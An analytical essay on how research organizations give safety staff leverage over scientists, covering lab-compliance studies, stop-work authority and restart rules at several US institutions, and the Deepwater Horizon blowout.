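# Giving safety staff leverage over researchers: stop-work authority, embedded representatives, committees and reporting lines

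## Why safety staff lack leverage over researchers

Safety staff in research organizations inspect workplaces, train researchers and advise them on hazards and the law, but they seldom direct the research. In a university, a senior scientist with a large budget and a permanent post usually directs it, and the safety officer who finds fault with that scientist's laboratory ranks well below the scientist. Sociologists have studied this imbalance since at least 2001, mainly in university laboratories that handle chemicals, radioactive materials and infectious agents. Companies that build advanced AI have a comparable division of labour, in which safety teams assess models that other researchers train.

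A death at the University of California, Los Angeles shows how little an inspection can achieve by itself. On 29 December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician, was transferring a chemical that burns on contact with air when it spilled from the syringe and set fire to her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) recounts that university inspectors had visited the laboratory two months earlier and told the professor in charge that people there were working without lab coats. The laboratory did not correct the problem, and the safety office did not go back to check. The inspectors' letter listed 31 findings, according to *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013). Prosecutors charged the professor and the university but won no conviction against either.

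### The people in and around a laboratory

A principal investigator (PI) leads a research group, holds its funding and is responsible for its safety. Graduate students, technicians and postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) do most of the laboratory work, and larger groups also employ a laboratory manager. One of these people often serves as the group's safety representative alongside their other work. All of them depend on the PI for a salary, a degree or a reference.

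The central environmental health and safety (EHS) office inspects, trains and advises. Several of the studies below took place at "Eastern University", a pseudonym for a large research university whose EHS office employed more than fifty people, each with a specialty such as radiation, chemical exposure or waste. Biosafety officers specialize in viruses, toxins and other biological materials. They read a group's research plans, assign the laboratory a biosafety level from 1 (least risky) to 4, and help the PI obtain the internal licence the work requires.

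The department chair, a professor who heads the department, ranks between the PI and the university's leadership. Eastern also gave its departments EHS coordinators, generalists who inspect laboratories and press researchers to fix problems. The coordinators reported to the chairs. Huising and Silbey observed in *Governing the gap* (2011) that the chairs paid the coordinators little attention unless an accident or a persistent violation forced them to.

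A university therefore has two chains of command. Professors govern themselves by committee and consent, while the administration runs from the top down. Safety staff belong to the administration, but the hazards they must control are on the professors' side of the university.

### How a PI can ignore an inspector

The plainest reason is researchers' rank. A poor inspection report does not threaten a tenured professor's job. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) compared laboratory scientists with truck drivers and factory workers, and found that truckers feared inspectors because an inspector could take away their licence. Professors had no such fear, and mostly saw the inspector as an obstacle for an assistant to deal with. When a "star" professor's laboratory failed an inspection, university staff would often do the repairs themselves instead of insisting that the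 professor do them.

Research grants help pay for a university's basic functions, and successful scientists attract more grants and prestige. An administrator who disciplines a successful PI therefore risks losing income the university needs, while a dispute with a safety officer does the PI very little harm.

Outsiders also have trouble understanding the work. One chemist told Gray and Silbey that laboratories make substances whose hazards nobody yet knows, so rules written for the repeated processes and large volumes of factories do not fit. Other scientists mocked the rule that all waste jars must be capped, since some acids will burst a tightly sealed jar. These complaints have some merit, but Gray and Silbey noticed that the scientists who made them often had little or no direct contact with regulators. Safety staff did not always have answers either. City rules at Eastern required clear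 corridors, but when a coordinator asked the university's own safety specialist how many feet that meant, the specialist could only judge each corridor individually. A department administrator said that coordinators lost face each time they could not answer a scientist's question.

The last reason is that universities are what organization theorists call "loosely coupled". Their parts respond to one another only weakly, so a policy adopted at the centre may change little in a given department. Huising and Silbey quote George Shultz, who had managed in business, government and academia, to the effect that in a university nobody is supposed to tell anybody to do anything. They point out that loose coupling lets departments adapt to local conditions, keeps a breakdown in one department from spreading to the rest, and preserves the scientific freedom that the university exists to protect. But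 it also means that a safety rule can be in force everywhere on paper while each laboratory decides for itself what to do about it.

### Formal, manifest and relational authority

Federal rules and university policy give safety officers the authority to inspect, require training and withhold licences. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, distinguishes three senses of "authority" to explain why these formal rights often fail to get people to comply.

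Formal authority is the right to give orders. It comes from a position, a licence or a rule, and is usually backed by some power to reward or punish. Manifest authority, a term Huising takes from the sociologist Dennis Wrong, is the capacity to order or forbid a specific act and have people obey. An officer can hold formal authority for an entire career and rarely exercise manifest authority, because the other party has to recognize the order, accept it as legitimate and carry it out. Relational authority is the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily, and it develops through repeated dealings with them. An officer who obtains obedience only by threatening to close a laboratory has manifest authority at that moment but not relational authority.

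Doctors and lawyers in private practice seldom had to worry about these distinctions because their clients came by choice, needed help and stood to gain from the advice. A patient who ignores a dentist's advice comes back with worse teeth and pays more for treatment, so the dentist isn't harmed.

Huising argues that none of those conditions holds for a biosafety officer. The university assigns the scientists to the officer, and neither side can end the relationship. The officer depends on the scientists, rather than the reverse, because the officer can show that the job is done only if they cooperate. The officer's advice solves a problem for the university or the state, and often takes up the time of the person who must follow it. Expertise does not make up for these missing conditions. Two safety professions at Eastern had similar training and equal formal authority over the same 71 laboratories,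 yet researchers complained to managers many times about one and never about the other.

### Eastern University and its consent decree

Eastern, a university in the eastern United States, has more than 500 laboratories. From the Second World War until 2001, its safety specialists worked in separate groups for each type of hazard, largely managed themselves, and accounted for their work in an annual report. The university had no record of toxic emissions, spills or radioactive leaks.

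In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected a university campus for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations of hazardous-waste, clean-air and clean-water law. Both the agency and the university regarded all but one as minor, but the inspectors were troubled that they could not work out who was responsible for what. Nobody could trace a line of command from the laboratory bench through the safety specialists to the university's leadership. Practice also varied between laboratories. One was a model of good practice, while another had never had a spill but its staff could not show what they did to prevent one.

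Eastern settled through a consent decree, a negotiated agreement that spared it a trial and involved no admission of fault. The EPA usually allows six to twelve months to comply with such a decree, but it gave Eastern five years. In return, the university agreed to invent and publish a management system for research laboratories, made up of the defined roles, training courses, checklists, inspections and databases that an organization uses to monitor its own compliance.

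The new system moved formal responsibility for compliance from the specialists to the scientists. The chain of responsibility now ran from the PI to the department head, then to deans and vice presidents, and then to senior administrators. Safety staff advised and inspected but were not part of this chain. PIs had to sign a document confirming that they had read their responsibilities, and everyone in a laboratory had to take safety courses. The university's attorney repeatedly distinguished between who "actually does everything" and who "is responsible". It took hundreds of hours of negotiation to decide what should happen to a PI who did nothing.

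The final audit found that Eastern had met the terms of the decree, but that many professors knew little about the system they were now formally responsible for. Safety staff had expected this. In a practice audit, they had deliberately offered known "bad actors" for interview, partly to make the same people less likely to appear in the official sample.

Much of what sociologists know about leverage in laboratories comes from studies of this one campus by a small group of researchers who often wrote together. Their papers agree with one another, but that is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of several universities would be.

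### "Rank Has Its Privileges"

The best quantitative evidence on whether powerful scientists comply less comes from Basbug and colleagues. They call their site only "The University", though it too is in the eastern United States and has department coordinators and a safety system built in-house to meet EPA requirements. They obtained inspection records for 236 laboratories in nine departments from 2006 to 2010. The records listed 5,057 violations, or about 6.6 per laboratory per year, ranging from trivial ones, such as an untidy bench, to serious ones, such as mishandled chemical waste, a faulty fume hood or missing protective equipment. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and all inspectors used the same form, so a change of inspector cannot explain the results.

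The researchers measured status by whether the PI had tenure (182 did and 54 did not) and power by the research money the PI managed each year. They adjusted for the PI's age, sex, race, national origin, years at the university and doctoral institution, the number of publications and people in the laboratory, and the department and year. The table gives the estimated number of additional violations per laboratory per year. Funding is on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one unit means the budget slightly less than triples.

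| Model | Tenured PI | One log unit more funding | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure alone | +2.28 (p < 0.01) | not included | 236 |
| With adjustments | +2.92 (p < 0.05) | not included | 170 |
| With funding added | −0.82 (not significant) | +0.66 (p < 0.05) | 153 |
| With the PI's citation record added | −2.13 (not significant) | +1.22 (p < 0.05) | 55 |
| Each laboratory compared with itself over time | not included | +0.80 (p < 0.10) | 181 |

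Tenured PIs had clearly more violations, but the difference disappeared once the model included funding. Basbug and colleagues present tenure and funding as two separate predictors, which is more than the table supports. The finding on funding is firmer than the one on tenure. Tenured professors tend to have more funding, missing data removed a third of the laboratories from the third model, and the estimate for tenure became so imprecise that a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible.

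The association between funding and violations is also modest. In the third model, doubling a PI's budget is associated with roughly half a violation more per year. The most demanding test compares each laboratory with itself over time, which removes anything fixed about the group, such as its type of chemistry or its leader's temperament. In that test, the effect of funding is of similar size but misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, although the paper counts the hypothesis as confirmed. The same kind of comparison shows that laboratories had 5.6 more violations a year when their funding was in the highest band, around the top 5 percent, than when it was below the median. Few laboratories can have moved that far in five years, so a handful of cases may account for much of that figure.

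To explain these numbers, the study used 105 interviews with coordinators and central safety staff, some from the inspection years and others from 2017 to 2019. It grouped the reactions of unresponsive PIs into three kinds. Some PIs deny that the rules apply to their laboratory. Some dispute the finding, for instance by insisting that lab coats are unnecessary for this experiment. Others delegate the fix to a student or manager and take no further interest. One PI had received the same findings for several years and, when a department committee finally stepped in, said they had not seemed important. A coordinator described another professor, who held a prestigious chair, as "sort of untouchable"; that professor's laboratory manager gave safety training the lowest priority.

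Safety staff would first remind researchers, then explain, then threaten to involve the department head or the EPA, and in the worst cases fix the problem themselves. One coordinator sat beside a department head for two hours while he completed the online training he had been avoiding. Laboratories that failed repeatedly got a third letter, which threatened closure and warned that the university would have to notify federal funders. This letter always worked, yet a search of the records showed that the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud.

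The study covers only one university, in the early years of a new system. It counts violations, not injuries, and gives an untidy bench the same weight as a broken fume hood. Rich laboratories may have more violations simply because they have more equipment and chemicals to inspect, and headcount and publications are rough proxies for how much they have. The count also doesn't show whether a PI fixed last year's faults and acquired new ones or left the old ones alone. The claim that powerful scientists ignore feedback therefore rests largely on the interviews, and the researchers interviewed inspectors, not PIs. They acknowledge that they cannot say how common each reaction is, and they stress that the recalcitrant were a small minority of the faculty. Silbey's list of publications, which runs to 2026, includes no repeat of the inspection study elsewhere.

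### What rank leaves unexplained

Scientists follow some safety rules closely and disregard others. Silbey (2022), in *Why is Regulatory Compliance So Difficult?*, sorted 33 safety practices from laboratory fieldwork by how faithfully people followed them. The law aims to protect bodies and the environment, while scientists also worry about contaminated experiments and untrustworthy colleagues. Compliance was consistent for the 15 practices that bore on all four concerns, such as signing the radioactivity log and cleaning a biosafety cabinet. Scientists complied for show with rules they saw as serving only the environment, such as keeping corridors clear. Lab coats, the item at issue in Sangji's death, fell in between, and people decided case by case whether to wear them. For nine other practices, such as limiting phenol vapour, laboratories had made their own rules that no law required.

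Evans and Silbey (2021) conclude that scientists blend outside rules with their own expertise and so keep control of the work, sometimes more firmly than before. For example, someone who wrote to a laboratory about an unlogged radioactive spill thought it could cause a burn at most, and was more troubled that somebody had left a mess for others to clean. Inspectors may therefore be more likely to persuade researchers, even very senior professors, by showing that a hazard threatens the experiment than by citing the regulation. To do that, they need to know the particular laboratory, and they are unlikely to learn enough about it from two visits a year.

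### Four devices and four questions

Research organizations have tried to give safety staff more leverage in four main ways. They grant stop-work authority, the right to halt work that someone judges dangerous, even if it is another person's. They embed safety representatives in research groups, either by giving a researcher safety duties or by regularly sending in a trained specialist. They set up department safety committees, where researchers, managers and safety staff review hazards and can impose or recommend sanctions. And they change the reporting line so that safety staff answer to senior leaders rather than to the people whose work they inspect.

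Very different devices can be compared by asking four questions. The first is what the device lets safety staff see. At Eastern, formal inspections took place twice a year. The second is what it lets them stop, and whether anyone believes they will, since a university can threaten closure for years without ever doing it. The third is who can overrule them. In one case that Gray and Silbey describe, safety staff sealed a professor's office after he found asbestos under a floor tile, and they meant to keep him out for a week. An administrator sent in the facilities department instead, and the floor was repaired the next day. The fourth is who controls their careers. Eastern's coordinators reported to department chairs, who were themselves professors and close colleagues of the PIs being inspected.

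## Stop-work authority: who may halt what, and who may restart it

Research organizations use the phrase "stop work" for five things. A worker may refuse a task that could injure or kill them. Two colleagues may pause an experiment because one has a doubt. Someone may halt another person's work. A safety official may order people to stop because of imminent danger. An administrator may shut down a laboratory whose leader keeps breaking the rules.

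The rules of four US research organizations show the differences in who may halt and restart work. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2015, revised January 2026) covers laboratories, workshops and studios. Berkeley Lab and the accelerator laboratory SLAC are national laboratories that universities run for the Department of Energy. Berkeley Lab revised its policy in June 2025, and SLAC's rules are in its *Stop Work Procedure* (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, last revised its *Stop Work* (2014) directive in March 2024.

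| Kind of stop | Who may call it | Trigger | Scope | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | The worker assigned to it | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, and no time to bring in the regulator | That worker's own part in the task | US law has no restart rule |
| Pause | Anyone doing the work, or a colleague | Doubt or confusion | One task | The people who paused |
| Halting other people's work | All workers, or only faculty and staff | Usually an immediate danger | The dangerous activity and the area around it | Managers, usually together with the safety office |
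| Order against imminent danger | The safety office | Likely death, serious injury or major damage | The activity or area | The safety office |
| Order against non-compliance | A department chair, a dean's appointee or senior executives | Serious or repeated violations | A laboratory or a whole research programme | Often unclear; the order lasts until the laboratory resolves the problem |

### Refusing a dangerous task

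American workers have no general right to walk off a job because it might be unsafe, as the National Law Review points out. Federal law protects a worker who refuses a task only in narrow circumstances. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, explained them to investigators at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. All five of these conditions must hold:

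1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. The worker refuses in good faith.
3. The worker has no reasonable alternative.
4. The danger is too urgent to go through the regulator.
5. Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

Garrahan wrote the memo partly because investigators had been misapplying the urgency condition. They had dismissed complaints merely because the worker had not called OSHA. In one case, an employer fired a labourer about ten minutes after the labourer refused to drive a forklift without training. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) that the test is whether the worker had time to alert OSHA, so investigators should have asked what the labourer could have done in those ten minutes. A chemist beside a flask that may explode would probably meet the test, but one who has breathed solvent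 vapour for months probably would not, having had plenty of time to call an inspector.

OSHA has not been consistent about how urgent the danger must be. Its *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* says workers must genuinely believe in an "imminent" danger, but Garrahan told investigators that the risk need not be imminent. About 22 percent of the cases that OSHA's review bodies discussed in fiscal year 2014 involved a possible misapplication of the test. A worker whose employer retaliates has 30 days to complain, and only the secretary of labor can enforce the right.

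Even when this right protects the person who refuses a task, it does little about the hazard, because the employer can give the same task to someone else. It also covers only employees, so it does not protect a student whom the university does not employ.

Workers at Energy Department sites have a broader right under the Code of Federal Regulations. They may decline a task that poses an imminent risk to themselves, and they may also stop work when they discover that other employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard. Their employer may not punish them for it, provided they act responsibly and follow the site's procedures. The right to halt a colleague's work therefore rests on federal regulation at Berkeley and SLAC, but on university policy at Michigan. The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026), a proposal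 to loosen safety rules for the department's nuclear-energy contractors, does not list these rights among its changes.

### Pausing to clear up a doubt

Berkeley distinguishes a pause from a formal stop. A pause is informal and covers one task, and the person who paused can usually resume without asking anyone. In Berkeley's example, two people are working independently in a laboratory when one becomes worried about the other's work and asks them to pause. They talk and agree that everything is safe, and neither needs to involve a manager or EHS. A formal stop affects wider operations, and the people who called it cannot restart the work themselves.

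SLAC separates the initial stop from the formal stop-work procedure. Anyone who hears a request to stop must stop, even if the hazard is only suspected, and then discuss it with the person who asked. If they agree that the danger is imminent, the formal procedure begins. Otherwise they try to resolve the problem on the spot, and go to a supervisor if they can't.

Other sites have different thresholds for a stop-work order. Under Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program*, people at the Virginia physics laboratory "suspend" work when everyone agrees on the remedy and only has to carry it out. The program calls for a stop-work order when danger is imminent or when the people involved cannot settle a disagreement. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, the Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010) lets workers use their full stop-work authority just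 to get an instruction clarified.

### Halting someone else's work

At the University of Michigan, the right to halt work depends on whose work it is. Anyone in a laboratory, including students and visitors, must suspend their own work if they believe it could hurt somebody or damage the building. They must tell the laboratory director immediately, and work can continue once the problem is resolved. The university's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2025) titled this clause "Ability to Suspend Work", and the 2026 revision changed "Ability" to "Responsibility".

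Only "faculty and staff" have what the university calls stop-work authority, the power and duty to halt any activity that presents an immediate danger. The clause does not mention students. Elsewhere the policy lists students separately from staff, and the University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Resolution Policy* (2023) groups students with postdocs as "trainees". The duties listed for each role are consistent with this narrower reading of "faculty and staff". Graduate research assistants must suspend work when there is an imminent danger or when they are unsure of the procedure, and must report safety missteps to the director. Postdocs have the same duties and must also oversee the safety of the people they mentor, but their listed duties do not include halting anyone else's experiment.

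The most natural reading is that students, and probably postdocs, may warn a colleague but may not order them to stop. They do most of the laboratory work, so they are the most likely to see a colleague make a dangerous mistake.

Berkeley and SLAC give stop-work authority to everyone, whatever their experience. NIST's directive is less clear. NIST changed it in 2024 so that staff "instruct" others to stop instead of "urging" them. But under the section on responsibilities, staff still "recommend" a stop to people on a separate project, and the section on authorities lists only stopping one's own work and reporting concerns. Even so, staff must comply when a co-worker instructs them to stop. If they don't, the person who raised the concern can call the chief safety officer and request an inspection.

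### Orders from officials

Michigan's head of EHS, an assistant vice president, can order an immediate stop to anything that may cause death, serious injury or significant damage. Everyone involved must obey until EHS verifies that the hazard is under control. At NIST, any member of the safety office who finds an imminent danger must give an oral stop-work order, unless someone has already removed the danger and it is unlikely to recur. The chief safety officer then either lifts the order or puts it in writing, with conditions, and decides when it ends. Research managers don't decide whether either kind of order is issued or lifted.

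Action against persistent rule-breaking is much slower. The University of Michigan's *U-M Research and Academic Safety Escalation Process* (2025) gives a PI 30 days to fix an ordinary fault before the inspector tells the department chair. On day 60 a university-wide safety committee asks the school or college for a plan within 15 days, and on day 75 the matter can go to senior executives. A "critical" fault has a deadline of two days. The fatal fire at UCLA broke out two months after the finding about lab coats. On Michigan's ordinary timetable, that finding would only just have reached the university-wide committee by then.

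For serious or continued non-compliance, the department chair or a safety lead appointed by the dean can order a laboratory to stop work. The head of EHS has the final say in disputes over how serious the matter is and whether work needs to stop. Because this provision appears in the paragraph on non-compliance, it may not cover a dispute over a single dangerous experiment, although the head of EHS could settle one with an imminent-danger order. If the school or college cannot resolve a violation, four senior executives decide the response, up to closing the laboratory. The committees that oversee biosafety and animal research can also suspend work under their own rules.

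A stop-work order can cover far too much. In July 2004 G. Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, halted nearly all work there after two classified computer disks seemed to be missing, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). Nanos blamed a few employees who flouted the rules. By mid-August there were reports that the disks had never existed. Holian, a scientist at the laboratory, wrote in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005) that its scientists had not deserved such public humiliation and cared about injuries at least as much as management did.

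### A worked example: old solvent on a hotplate

Some common solvents, such as diethyl ether, slowly react with air to form peroxides, which can explode when heated or concentrated. Suppose a graduate student sees a labmate boiling down ether from a bottle opened two years ago, with no sign that anyone has tested it for peroxides.

At Michigan, the student must warn everyone nearby and suspend any of their own work that the hazard could affect. They can ask the labmate to turn off the heat, but the policy does not appear to let them order it. A labmate who agrees is suspending their own work. The laboratory director must be told immediately and must alert EHS, which reviews the correction afterwards. Work can resume without waiting for EHS approval.

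If the labmate refuses, the student can fetch the PI or a staff member, call EHS directly or, since an explosion could seriously hurt someone, dial 911. A staff technician who sees the same immediate danger must stop the heating and report it to the laboratory director, the department chair, the department or school safety committee, and EHS. Nobody may resume heating until the director, the committee and EHS have all verified that suitable controls are in place. They might require a peroxide test or a fresh bottle.

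The same flask therefore falls under two restart rules, depending on who spoke up. If the labmate stops when the student objects, the PI can settle the matter within the group and tell EHS, but if a technician intervenes, the PI needs agreement from two outside bodies. A PI who wants to avoid the delay has a reason to call every halt a voluntary suspension.

At Berkeley, the student could start with a pause. If the labmate produces a recent test that found no peroxides, and both are satisfied, they can resume heating without telling anyone else. If there is no test and the student believes the danger is imminent, the student can call a formal stop regardless of rank. The student then asks everyone involved to stop, warns people nearby, helps make the area safe, and notifies their managers and the site's operations centre.

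The managers of the responsible division then investigate, and may ask EHS to help. Before work resumes, they must correct any hazard, resolve differences of professional opinion and brief everyone affected, including the student. The division and EHS must also agree to the restart, but the student's agreement is not required.

### Who decides when work restarts

Calling a stop takes a few seconds. How long the stop lasts depends on the restart rule, which sets who must agree before work resumes, and on who settles disagreements. The table compares the rules that apply after a worker calls a formal stop. It includes Hanford, Jefferson Lab, an underground physics laboratory in South Dakota, and US offshore oil platforms. The South Dakota rules come from the Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Stop Work Standard* (2026), and the offshore rules come from the Code of Federal Regulations'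 *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*.

| Organization | Who must agree to restart | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Laboratory director, safety committee and EHS | Head of EHS |
| Berkeley Lab | Division managers and EHS | The restart conditions name no one |
| SLAC (imminent danger) | Department head, safety coordinator, chief safety officer, associate laboratory director and area manager | Associate laboratory director and chief safety officer |
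| NIST | Line manager | Safety office, after an inspection |
| Department of Energy (Hanford) | Manager and the worker who called the stop | Union safety representative and company management, who must agree |
| Jefferson Lab | Division manager, in writing | Chief operations officer |
| Sanford Underground Research Facility | Everyone affected | The standard names no one |
| Offshore platforms | The person with "ultimate work authority" | The same person |

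NIST's rule gives workers little more than the right to ask for a review. If the line manager evaluates the concern and finds no imminent danger, the manager explains why and directs staff to restart. A worker who still disagrees can go over the manager's head and call the chief safety officer.

Under Michigan's shared restart rule, a halt temporarily reverses the dependence that Huising described at Eastern, because the PI cannot resume the experiment until EHS is satisfied. This gives a professor who has ignored inspection letters for years a strong reason to respond to the safety office.

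It matters who settles a dispute over a stop, because a right to stop work is worth little if someone else can quickly undo it, as an administrator did with the asbestos closure at Eastern. Michigan's head of EHS could have insisted on the full precautions. At SLAC, anyone who thinks a restart is unsafe appeals to the associate laboratory director who authorized it and the chief safety officer who agreed to it. They may well reconsider, but they would be reviewing their own decision. Sweden lets a workplace safety representative suspend dangerous work until a government inspector decides, which puts the final decision outside the organization.

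For these reasons, the restart rule and the arbiter can matter more than the right to stop work. But they matter only after someone has called a stop, and Michigan apparently denies students that power. The policy also gives the head of a laboratory sole authority over final decisions on its safety standards, which is hard to reconcile with EHS having the last word. A PI could cite that provision to resist an order.

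### Do strict restart rules deter people from stopping?

A rule that makes work hard to restart also gives people a reason not to stop it. Suppose the technician at Michigan halts the heating and the ether turns out to contain no peroxides. The group may still lose days while a committee and EHS verify the controls, and the technician has to work beside the same people afterwards. Someone who expects this may say nothing. A strict rule could therefore lead to a few thoroughly reviewed stops while many smaller dangers go unreported.

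Research on stopping work gives this objection some support. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that a decision to stop depends on the circumstances of the work as well as the individual's willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that workers stopped often, usually to decide how to do a job rather than to prevent an accident. A rule that sent all such stops to a committee would turn many ordinary conversations into formal proceedings.

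At Hanford, by contrast, a demanding restart rule did not deter one worker from calling a stop, and the delay was short. A stop there lasts until the manager and the worker who called it agree on a solution or, failing that, until company management and the union safety representative agree. A single union employee halted work at the site's radioactive waste tanks over a concern about beryllium, a toxic metal. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* reported that the stop lasted from late Monday afternoon until mid-afternoon on Tuesday. This one case cannot show how many others kept quiet. A graduate student who needs a reference from the PI is also in a weaker position than Hanford's workers, who can stay anonymous by asking a safety representative to call the stop for them.

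Strict restart rules may even encourage some people to speak up. If the PI can restart the work alone, a junior researcher has to win an argument with the PI, but if EHS must agree, the researcher only has to raise the concern and EHS can argue the case. A practitioner interviewed by SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, suggested another way to reduce hesitation, which is to restart the work but move anyone who still thinks it unsafe to another job without penalty. This protects the worried person but, like the legal right to refuse, leaves their colleagues exposed to the hazard.

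Much of the conflict disappears if the strict rule applies only to serious dangers, as it does at Berkeley and SLAC. People can then raise a doubt easily, and EHS becomes involved in the restart when somebody might be badly hurt. The weak point is the boundary between a pause and a stop-work order. Berkeley's example of a pause ends when two people agree that the work is safe, but a first-year student may agree with a senior postdoc simply because the postdoc is senior. Jefferson Lab partly addresses this by requiring a stop-work order when the two cannot settle a disagreement, though the student still has to be willing to keep disagreeing.

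## Whether people use the right to stop, and whether it prevents harm

The case for stop-work authority depends on four premises:

1. People near the work see the danger.
2. They judge correctly that it is serious enough to justify stopping.
3. They hold back mainly because they lack permission.
4. Stopping leads to safer work.

A stop-work policy directly gives people only permission to stop work. In the case of the old ether, someone must also notice the date on the bottle, know that peroxides can explode, and think an objection is worth the trouble. The laboratory must then deal with the solvent, or stopping will only postpone the danger.

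### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over the next 87 days. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had done the cementing. All three had stop-work policies, and Transocean's required every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. Nobody used this authority that day, although every witness who testified to the federal investigators knew about it, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011).

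The crew had good reason to stop about two hours before the explosions. They were sealing the well so that the rig could leave, and had to check that the cement would hold back the oil and gas. They used a "negative test", which simulates conditions in the well after the rig has gone. The first test showed a pressure difference between two pipes, which should have alerted them to a problem with the cement or the test itself. They discussed it, ran a second test on one of the pipes, and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. After watching that pipe for 30 minutes and seeing no flow, they wrongly concluded at about 7:45 p.m. that the cement had passed. They did not notice that the well was flowing until 9:42 p.m., and by then drilling mud was shooting up into the derrick.

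The Deepwater Horizon crew saw a warning and explained it away. People who believe that a test has succeeded have no reason to use their right to stop. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also concluded that the work went ahead although repeated tests had not shown the cement to be sound. Because the crew thought the test had succeeded, a rule against proceeding without a successful test might not have helped unless someone else had read the results.

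The bureau found no evidence that the crew were aware of the multiple anomalies of 19 and 20 April, but it also named their failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the blowout. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the crew saw individual readings without understanding what they meant together. In that case, the crew mainly failed to diagnose the problem, and permission to stop work could not correct that.

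There had been earlier signs that good relations on the rig did not make its crew good at recognizing danger. On 8 March the crew took about 30 minutes to notice an influx of oil and gas, and BP did not investigate the delay. That same month, auditors from Lloyd's Register praised the rig's strong team culture and trust between crews, but warned that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". A Transocean manager wrote that workers who had not learned to identify hazards for themselves were only following their supervisor's lead.

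The people with the right to stop also lacked some of the information they needed, which was held ashore. BP had made several decisions that increased the risk, such as relying on a single cement barrier, and had not explained to Transocean that the danger was growing. Donald Vidrine, a BP supervisor on the rig, noted the odd test results. Mark Hafle, a BP engineer who might have helped interpret them, did not investigate, and the bureau listed this as a possible contributing cause.

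Money may also have influenced people's judgement. Cost-related measures determined 60 percent of the rig employees' bonuses, and safety determined 20 percent. The investigators examined 13 performance evaluations of BP staff, and 12 of them counted cost savings. The bureau thought Transocean's bonuses created conflicting priorities, but found no evidence that the company directly rewarded decisions to put off maintenance or avoid downtime. The bonus formula also cannot show whether the crew would have interpreted the test differently under another pay scheme.

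### The US offshore rule

The government proposed compulsory stop-work authority for offshore operators on 14 September 2011, the same day as the bureau's report. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which now regulates offshore safety, issued the final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). It took effect in June 2013, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SEMS II Rule Mandates Stop Work Authority* (2013).

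The current text of eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires that the operator's employees and contractors all have the authority and responsibility to stop work, "without fear of reprisal", when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Operators must explain the procedure to new workers, review it at safety meetings and include it in every job safety analysis, the written list of a task's steps, hazards and precautions.

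On Deepwater Horizon, this would mostly have given people a right to stop work that they already had. The protection against reprisal might have helped someone who was worried but afraid to speak. For a crew that had misread the test, other parts of the regulations matter more: operators must train workers to recognize hazards, and must review how a change of plan would affect safety before making it.

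The rule also deals with confusion over who is in charge. Three days before the blowout, John Guide, a BP manager, complained in an email about constant last-minute changes and asked, "What is my authority?" Operators must now give one person "ultimate work authority", including when several connected facilities are working together, and make sure everyone knows who it is. This gives a worried worker someone to go to, but that person also decides on restarts, so the outcome depends heavily on their judgement.

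### Is permission what people lack?

Weber and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, who described both social and practical pressures. Workers might fear how others would react, disagree with them about the risk, or doubt that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security also mattered.

The focus groups did provide some evidence that formal permission helps. Workers could point to a stop-work policy or a specific procedure as their reason for stopping, which made the decision seem less like a personal accusation. Support from managers and teammates also helped. Weber and colleagues concluded that the formal right has to be part of a workplace that supports stopping.

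Practitioners give similar accounts. Those interviewed for Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* said that some workers feared punishment or ostracism, while others knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up. The University of Delaware's *Stopping Work Safety Talk* adds the fear of looking scared or being thought a "snitch". These obstacles are plausible, but neither source gives figures on how common they are.

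One remedy for fear of speaking up is to teach people to be more assertive. Airlines tried this in crew resource management, a form of training whose early versions emphasized speaking up to superiors. In their review of the research, Havinga and colleagues report that some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises. But researchers have not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere. A real benefit could be hard to detect, because the courses teach several skills at once and serious accidents are rare. The evidence therefore does not prove assertiveness training useless, but it gives little reason to expect the training to reduce accidents. Whether people speak up also depends on the listener, the climate in the group and the organization's policies, which do not change when one junior person takes a course.

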